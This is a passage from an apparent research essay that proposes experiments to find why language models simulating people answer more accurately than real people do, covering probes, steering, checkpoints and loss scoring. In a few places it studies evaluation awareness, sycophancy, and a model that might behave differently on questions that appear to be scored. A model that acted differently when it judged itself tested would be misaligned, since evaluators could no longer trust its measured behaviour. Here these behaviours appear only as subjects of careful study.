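Finding the true answer in a model's activations with a probe tells us little about whether the model also represents the errors people make. Every explanation of why simulated people are too accurate allows the model to represent the true answer. It would be more useful to find the distribution of human errors in the activations of a model whose simulated people do not reproduce it.

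Even probing for the truth has known problems. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A falsehood that many people once believed is also more likely to appear in text. According to the review of earlier work in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), models may represent truth partly in subject-specific ways, so a probe trained on geography could fail on arithmetic. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that most disagreements between a probe and the model's output occur when one of them is uncertain. A disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the model has a definite answer but does not output it.

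*Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers may learn to recognize whether the model knows the subject, rather than whether a particular answer is right, because models tend to answer correctly when they know the subject and incorrectly when they don't. The paper addresses this by training the probe only on questions that the model answers correctly, with plausible wrong answers generated by the model as the false examples.

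The same problem would affect a probe for human errors. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so a probe could predict how many people fail by detecting the model's own uncertainty, even if the model had no information about people's errors. A convincing probe would have to predict which wrong answer people give on questions that are easy for the model.

A probe must also be trained on human data, so it is difficult to tell whether the knowledge was in the model or came from the labels. For example, the regression that predicted people's gambles from Llama 3's embeddings was fitted to human choices. Testing the probe on new kinds of question would help. It would also help to change the activations the probe reads and check whether the simulated people's mistakes change too. Without that second test, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the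 model uses it. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

Even if a probe finds that a model knows the human errors, the model may fail to produce them because it doesn't use what it knows, rather than because of a preference for the truth. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar failure in ordinary question answering, where models had to choose between two candidate answers. Separate questions checked whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that supported the right one. One Claude configuration answered both checks correctly for 76% of the questions, but chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. A preference for the truth would have favored the right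 candidate, so it can't explain these errors. A model could leave its knowledge of human errors unused in the same way.

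## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change something that matters under one explanation but not under another, then see whether the accuracy of simulated people falls towards that of real people. Measuring a simulated pupil's score again is not enough, because two models can make the pupil too accurate for different reasons. The table gives the predictions for five such changes, assuming that each explanation is the only cause. Test inference has two rows because the model may infer either an answer key or an examiner.

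| Explanation | Post-training removed | Exam wording removed | Person's earlier errors supplied | Errors from other subjects added before post-training | Facts replaced by invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-seeking | falls* | stays high* | stays high* | stays high* | stays high* |
| Test inference, answer key | stays high* | falls* | falls* | stays high* | stays high* |
| Test inference, examiner | falls* | falls* | stays high* | stays high* | stays high* |
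| Open prompt | stays high* | stays high* | falls* | stays high* | stays high* |
| Few recorded errors | stays high* | stays high* | falls* | falls | falls* |
| Memorization | stays high* | stays high* | stays high* | stays high* | falls* |

An asterisk marks a prediction shared by at least one other explanation, which means the change alone cannot separate them. Only one of the thirty predictions has no asterisk. But no two rows are the same, so the five changes together could separate all the explanations. Removing the exam wording is especially important because it is the only change that separates correctness-seeking from an inferred examiner, or an inferred answer key from an open prompt.

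Correctness-seeking predicts a fall without post-training only if post-training created the preference for correct answers. In the last column, the model reads the invented facts in a passage, so it has the right answers even though they are not common in its training text. Leong and colleagues ran a test of this kind with invented passages, and the models stayed too accurate.

### Scoring a simulation

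Suppose that 5% of people answer a two-choice question correctly, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%. The model's loss is -ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, for each person's correct answer and -ln 0.05, or about 3.00 nats, for each wrong one.

expected loss = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 3.00 = 2.85 nats

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 5% has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20 nats. The minimum is not zero because the model cannot predict which individuals will know the answer. Researchers should report the excess loss, meaning the loss above this minimum (here 2.65 nats), because the minimum differs from question to question.

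When there are several wrong answers, the excess loss has two parts:

excess loss = excess from how often people are right + share of people who are wrong × excess from which mistake they make

Suppose 5% of people answer correctly, 60% make one mistake and 35% make another. A model that swaps the probabilities of the two mistakes has an excess loss of only 0.13 nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% and divides the rest between the mistakes in the correct proportions has an excess loss of 2.65 nats. The first model predicts the right error rate but the wrong mix of mistakes, while the second predicts the right mix but far too few errors. An overall score would not show which of these problems a model has.

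Researchers also need to separate a model that has become more certain from one that has moved towards the truth. They can compare the log-odds of the right answer against the most common mistake, before and after post-training:

log-odds after = a × log-odds before + b

An *a* above 1 means the model has become more certain of whatever it already favoured. A *b* above 0 means it has moved towards the right answer on every question. If a base model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, its log-odds are -2.94. An *a* of 2 lowers the probability to 0.3%, while a *b* of 5 raises it to 89%. To estimate both numbers, researchers need some questions on which the base model favours the right answer and others on which it favours the mistake.

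The value of *a* probably does change. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told six base models and their post-trained versions how common AI texts were, then asked them whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. When he changed the stated frequency, the base models changed their log-odds too little, and most of the post-trained models changed theirs too much.

Researchers should also ask the model directly what percentage of people give each answer. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe a human distribution more accurately than they reproduce it when they answer as individuals. Centaur, by contrast, ranked second at answering as individuals and last at describing the distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares matched base and post-trained models on the same two tasks for opinion surveys. If a model forecasts the human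 mistakes accurately but its simulated people don't make them, missing records cannot be the whole explanation.

### Checkpoints from every stage of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, of a model from each stage of training. Researchers could use these checkpoints to find the stage at which simulated people become too accurate. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) says that a lack of models with such checkpoints has held back research, and names the OLMo family as an exception. The newer Olmo 3 models are fully open, so researchers can also check their training data.

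The experiment would give every checkpoint the same persona prompts and questions, and estimate *a* and *b* after each stage. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair to the base model, which may not produce an answer at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this by putting three example answers in the base model's prompt. One version keeps their lists and other formatting, and another removes the formatting but keeps the content. A study of human errors would need a further control, because three correct examples could lead the model to answer correctly too. The example answers should be right about as often as the simulated people are, and should be included in every checkpoint's prompt. Researchers can also read the probabilities of the possible answers, as Binz and colleagues did, so that the model doesn't have to write anything.

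If the base checkpoint already simulated people who knew too much, this would count against the inferred examiner and against the view that post-training creates a preference for correct answers. If its simulated people made mistakes at the human rate, this would be evidence that the other proposed causes are not enough to produce the failure, because an answer key, an open prompt, missing records and memorized answers should all affect a base model too.

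Researchers have run parts of this experiment on other tasks, and supervised fine-tuning often made the largest difference. Laubrock found that the change in authorship judgments occurred at this stage in both models for which he had all the checkpoints. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo-2-7B had 194 recall failures in 400 trials as a base model, 58 after supervised fine-tuning, and 49 and 48 after the two later stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the later stages had no systematic effect on how Olmo 3 models chose between gambles, but its comparison began after supervised fine-tuning.

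None of these studies measured how often simulated people were right at each stage of training. If the simulated people's accuracy followed the same pattern, rewards for correct answers could not be the main cause, because those rewards come later. The model would instead have learned to make simulated people right too often by imitating correct examples.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* acknowledges that comparing checkpoints also cannot isolate the effect of one training objective, because each stage changes several things. To isolate that effect, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same dialogues, with correct answers in one set and real people's answers in the other. If both copies then simulated equally accurate people, the correctness of the training answers could not be the cause.

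Laubrock's training study comes closest to the proposed experiment with correct and human answers. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's authorship judgments improved on newspaper and textbook texts, but on chat messages it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers even where what it learned doesn't apply, as the habit version of correctness-seeking requires. But all the labels were correct and the model wasn't playing a role, so the proposed experiment still has to be done.

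### The same questions in an exam, a diary and a conversation

To separate test inference from an open prompt, researchers can vary the setting and the description of the person independently. They would put each question in an exam, a diary and a conversation, and pair each setting with no description, a short description and a detailed one, for a total of nine prompts per question.

If simulated people made more mistakes in the diary and the conversation than in the exam, whatever the description, that would support test inference. If they made more mistakes as the description became more detailed, whatever the setting, that would support the open-prompt view. If accuracy stayed high in all nine prompts, that would count against both views. If more detailed descriptions led to more mistakes only outside the exam, that would mean that both causes were present and that the exam wording could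 cancel the effect of the description.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) shows how to write such prompts for a base model. The prompt contains the title of a forum thread, the opening post, the replies so far and the name of the next user, with no instructions. The model then writes that user's reply. A researcher could write a thread in which somebody asks how many bones people have and several users have already guessed.

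This experiment needs at least three controls:

- Real people should answer in each setting. Someone who mentions the melting point of aluminium in a diary has probably just looked it up, so a diary could make even a perfect predictor more accurate.
- The prompts should give the same information about the person in each setting. Otherwise a chatty style might suggest a less educated speaker, and the researcher would have changed the description along with the setting.
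- In separate sessions, the models should say whether each prompt looks like a test. Singh and Chaudhary found that editing became less effective in some larger models, which they attribute to the models' greater use of context and memory. A diary prompt that still looks like a test cannot count against test inference.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment with questions that people often get wrong. Xu and colleagues' simulated learners knew too much even in conversation with a teacher, but a teacher's questions are much like an oral exam. In the Norwegian prompt, Balog and Bakken told the models that the pupil was "taking a reading comprehension test". A simpler first step would be to remove those words and change nothing else.

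### A growing record of one person's answers

A person's past mistakes are evidence about both the person and the kind of document. Researchers could give a model zero, one, two, four, eight or more of someone's earlier answers and measure the excess loss on the next answer.

The context-mixture formula shows how quickly a good predictor should adjust. Suppose that, given the prompt, there is a 97% chance that the answers come from an answer key, which is right 98% of the time, and a 3% chance that they come from a lay person, who is right 5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the record grows, assuming the earlier questions were equally hard.

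| Earlier answers in the prompt | Probability of an answer key | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| One wrong answer | 40% | 43% |
| Two wrong answers | 1% | 6% |

Two mistakes are enough to rule out almost completely that the document is an answer key. If a model's simulated person stayed 95% accurate after eight mistakes, misjudging the document could not alone explain the result. With an open prompt, accuracy could fall more slowly, because an expert also makes some mistakes and the model has to work out how much this person knows.

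The model might also produce wrong answers simply because the record of a person's answers contains many of them, without inferring anything about the person. To check this, researchers could replace the record with one from somebody who had the same score but made different mistakes. If the model still simulated the original person equally well, it would have learned from the record only how often to be wrong. Researchers could also correct the mistakes in the record, which should make the simulated person answer more questions correctly again.

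If the model's accuracy stayed high no matter how many errors it was shown, this would be evidence against the explanations based on the answer key, the open prompt and missing records. If accuracy quickly fell to the human level, this would be evidence against a strong preference for correct answers, an examiner who always rewards them, and memorized answers that dominate in every context. If the model matched the human error rate but kept making different mistakes from people, it would probably lack records of how people get such questions wrong.

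Existing evidence covers only parts of this design. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), a learner's earlier ratings improved predictions of their later ones, but the correlations often stayed low. Ratings of feedback have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether a record of someone's earlier answers would make a simulated person less accurate. Binz and colleagues' transcripts contain long records of real answers, and researchers could cut them at different points without collecting new data.

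*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven post-trained models each play a student defending one wrong answer. A teacher then gave feedback, only some of which addressed the misconception behind the answer. A real student should change their mind mainly when the feedback is relevant, but the models gave up the wrong answer about equally often whether or not it was. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with others, but a preference for the truth could produce the same result. To separate the two, the teacher could argue for a different wrong answer. A sycophantic model would accept it, while a model that preferred the truth would not.

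### A small model and an invented world

Nobody knows how many human errors a large model's training data contain, so nobody knows exactly what a perfect predictor trained on those data would output. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on text they have written themselves.

Researchers could invent several thousand facts about an imaginary country and two kinds of speaker, experts who are right 95% of the time and lay people who are right 5% of the time. The training text would contain statements by both about some facts, and statements only by experts about the rest. The researchers would then ask the model what a lay person would say about a fact that only experts had discussed. A good predictor should have learned from the other facts that lay people are usually wrong, and should give the right answer a probability near 5%.

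The researchers could vary the share of facts with recorded lay errors from 1% to 50% to measure how many records the model needs. If the model made lay speakers too accurate only when records were scarce, this would support the view that training data hold too few recorded errors. If it predicted lay speakers well with very few records, this view would be much less plausible. The researchers could then train a copy of the model to answer correctly as an assistant, and check whether its lay speakers also became more accurate. If they didn't, a habit learned as the assistant would be a less likely cause of the excess accuracy.

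*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it did not include different speakers. Krestnikov trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the wrong ones combined. The table shows how much probability an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution.

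| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share for a frequency-matching model | Share for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 50% | 59.0% |
| One error per problem, always from the same false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| Four random errors per problem (a larger set of problems) | 20% | 36.1% |

The model favoured the correct solution when the errors followed no pattern, even though nothing in its training rewarded correctness. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the preference disappeared, and the result fell slightly below 50%, which Krestnikov attributes to the length of the solutions. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, but three smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution on this measure.

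Human errors are partly irregular, so a similar effect could make simulated people somewhat too accurate without any post-training. But the effect is too small to explain the Norwegian results. With one random error per problem, the odds of a correct solution were about 1.4 times what the frequencies implied, and with four, they were about 2.3 times. Applying these factors to the pupils' 68.7% would give 76% and 83%, but GPT-5.4 got 97.4%.

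Krestnikov also shows how easily a study can overstate a model's preference for the truth. Suppose that half of the text gives the right answer and the other half is divided equally among ten wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for the truth. In the experiment with one random error per problem, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of such comparisons. Researchers should therefore compare the probability of the right answer with the total for all the wrong ones.

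Another part of the design comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which trains small models on artificial facts with a chosen share of true statements. It tests whether a model can recognize that one statement is false and use this to predict the next. The full experiment, still only a proposal, would combine this setup with named speakers and missing records.

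A small model may also behave differently from a large one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that may help with this problem. The method fine-tunes a model on artificial documents that each begin with the invented fact they rely on, so that the model learns to treat new facts in a prompt as things it already knows. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training the model separately on each fact, and on others it did worse, but it improved as the number of training facts grew. Researchers could then ask such a model what an ordinary person would say about a fact that the model accepts but that no person has ever written about.

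### Probes and steering during role-play

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model while it simulates a fallible person. One probe would estimate whether the model represents the prompt as a test. Another would try to predict which mistake the person is likely to make on questions the model can easily answer. If the second probe worked on new subjects while the simulated person kept answering correctly, the model would contain information about the mistake without using it. This would count against the view that the records are missing. If the probe failed, that would support the view, but less strongly.

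Steering tests whether information represented in the model affects its answer. Researchers add a pattern to the model's activations that makes the prompt seem more or less like a test. If making it seem less like a test made simulated pupils less accurate but left the model's own maths unchanged, this would strongly support the test-inference explanation. A random pattern of the same strength should have no such effect.

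Earlier work suggests that steering alone may be too weak to tell the explanations apart. Singh and Chaudhary changed models' judgments that a prompt was a test in 27% of cases by steering, 48% by editing the prompt and 71% by doing both. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, sentences in the prompt also changed the model's behaviour more than steering did. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the test pattern, the models remarked more often that they were being tested, but steering them away did not consistently reduce these remarks, which were already rare. An experiment on role-play should therefore measure the simulated person's answers instead of counting remarks.

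The probes also have to work equally well at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for truth became more accurate after post-training in Olmo 3, regardless of the number of labelled examples. A probe's score could therefore rise because information the model already had has become easier to read. Researchers should train a new probe for each checkpoint and also test the earlier probe on that checkpoint.

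Laubrock also copied activations between checkpoints. In the authorship task, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text, such as those of the question. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations at these later positions transferred the effect of post-training, while copying those at the text's positions did not. Post-training had therefore mostly changed how the model used its information about the text.

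Laubrock got the opposite result when he asked whether negated statements were true. The probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected them. If post-training strengthens the link between what a model represents as true and how it answers, and this also happens during role-play, simulated children will give too many correct answers. Researchers could test this by copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one after the description of the child. If the simulated child then made human mistakes, the post-trained model would still be able to produce them. No published study appears to have tried this.

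### Testing for a habit or a goal

Evidence that a model favours correct answers would not show whether it does so out of habit or because it has the goal of being right. A habit should weaken as prompts become less like the ones on which the model learned it, whereas a model with the goal should stay correct as long as it understands the question. Researchers could test this by estimating *b*, the pull towards the right answer, for quiz questions, forum posts, letters and unusual languages. If *b* shrank as the prompts became less familiar, this would point to a habit.

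The more direct test is to reward errors. The prompt could say that the model scores a point only when its answer matches what a particular person said, and show several rounds in which wrong answers earned points. A model that answers correctly out of habit might need a few rounds to adjust, but should then start giving wrong answers that score. A model with a goal of being right would keep giving correct answers even when they lose points. Researchers should also reward an arbitrary response, such as always choosing the second option, to check that the model can follow this kind of scoring.

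The experiment must also specify which mistake the model should make. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) offers a suitable method. It tells 13 models to answer questions as if they held a particular misconception about Python, with two questions for each of 30 documented misconceptions. The scoring separates answers that follow the misconception from other wrong answers and from correct ones. Other wrong answers show that the model failed to work out the consequences of the misconception. Frequent correct answers, even though the prompt specifies the error, are better evidence of a pull towards the truth.

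Researchers can also tell the model how often people are right. If the prompt states that one adult in twenty knows the number of bones, and the simulated adults still give the right number 95% of the time, neither an open prompt nor a lack of records can explain the result. Since most of Laubrock's post-trained models responded too strongly to a stated frequency, they would probably respond to this one too.

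If a prompt is not enough, researchers can train the model with rewards for matching human mistakes. If the cause is a habit, it should weaken and stay weak on new subjects. If the cause is a goal, a capable model might produce the mistakes only on questions that appear to be scored, so researchers would have to include questions with no sign of scoring. Mistakes that disappeared on those questions would suggest a goal, but the result would look the same if training had removed a habit for only one kind of prompt. Researchers could tell these apart by varying the wording and the signs of scoring independently, since the mistakes should depend on the wording if the cause is a habit and on the signs of scoring if it is a goal.

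### Changes that affect more than one cause

The predictions at the start of this section assume that one cause acts alone, but exam wording might both suggest an answer key and trigger a habit of answering correctly. Removing that wording would then lower accuracy for two reasons. Researchers can partly separate them by testing a base model and its post-trained version with and without the wording. If removing it lowered accuracy equally in both, post-training would not explain the effect. If accuracy fell only in the post-trained version, an examiner or a habit would be a more likely explanation than an answer key.

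Post-training also changes how certain a model is, and the effect on its accuracy in simulating people depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models do better on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models do better on questions where people agree. A study's choice of questions could therefore favour either kind of model. One solution is to pair a question that 90% of people get right with one on which 90% make the same mistake. People agree equally strongly on both, so if the model already favours the popular answer to each, greater certainty should have about the same effect on how well it matches human answers. A pull towards the correct answer would improve the match on the first question and worsen it on the second.

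*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base version. With only one wording per question, researchers could mistake this sensitivity for an effect of the persona or the setting, so each condition needs many paraphrases.

Some prompts change the model's role and its information at the same time. Gui and Toubia, for example, told the model the design of the price experiment and also made it a forecaster. Researchers should test the model both playing the person and forecasting the answer, each with and without the extra information. That information should be the same in both roles, with the same wording where possible.

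Unknown training data are harder to control for. With fully open models, researchers can search the training data for the questions and the human answers. New questions protect an experiment only until somebody publishes them. Binz and colleagues keep the Psych-201 test set in a restricted-access repository.
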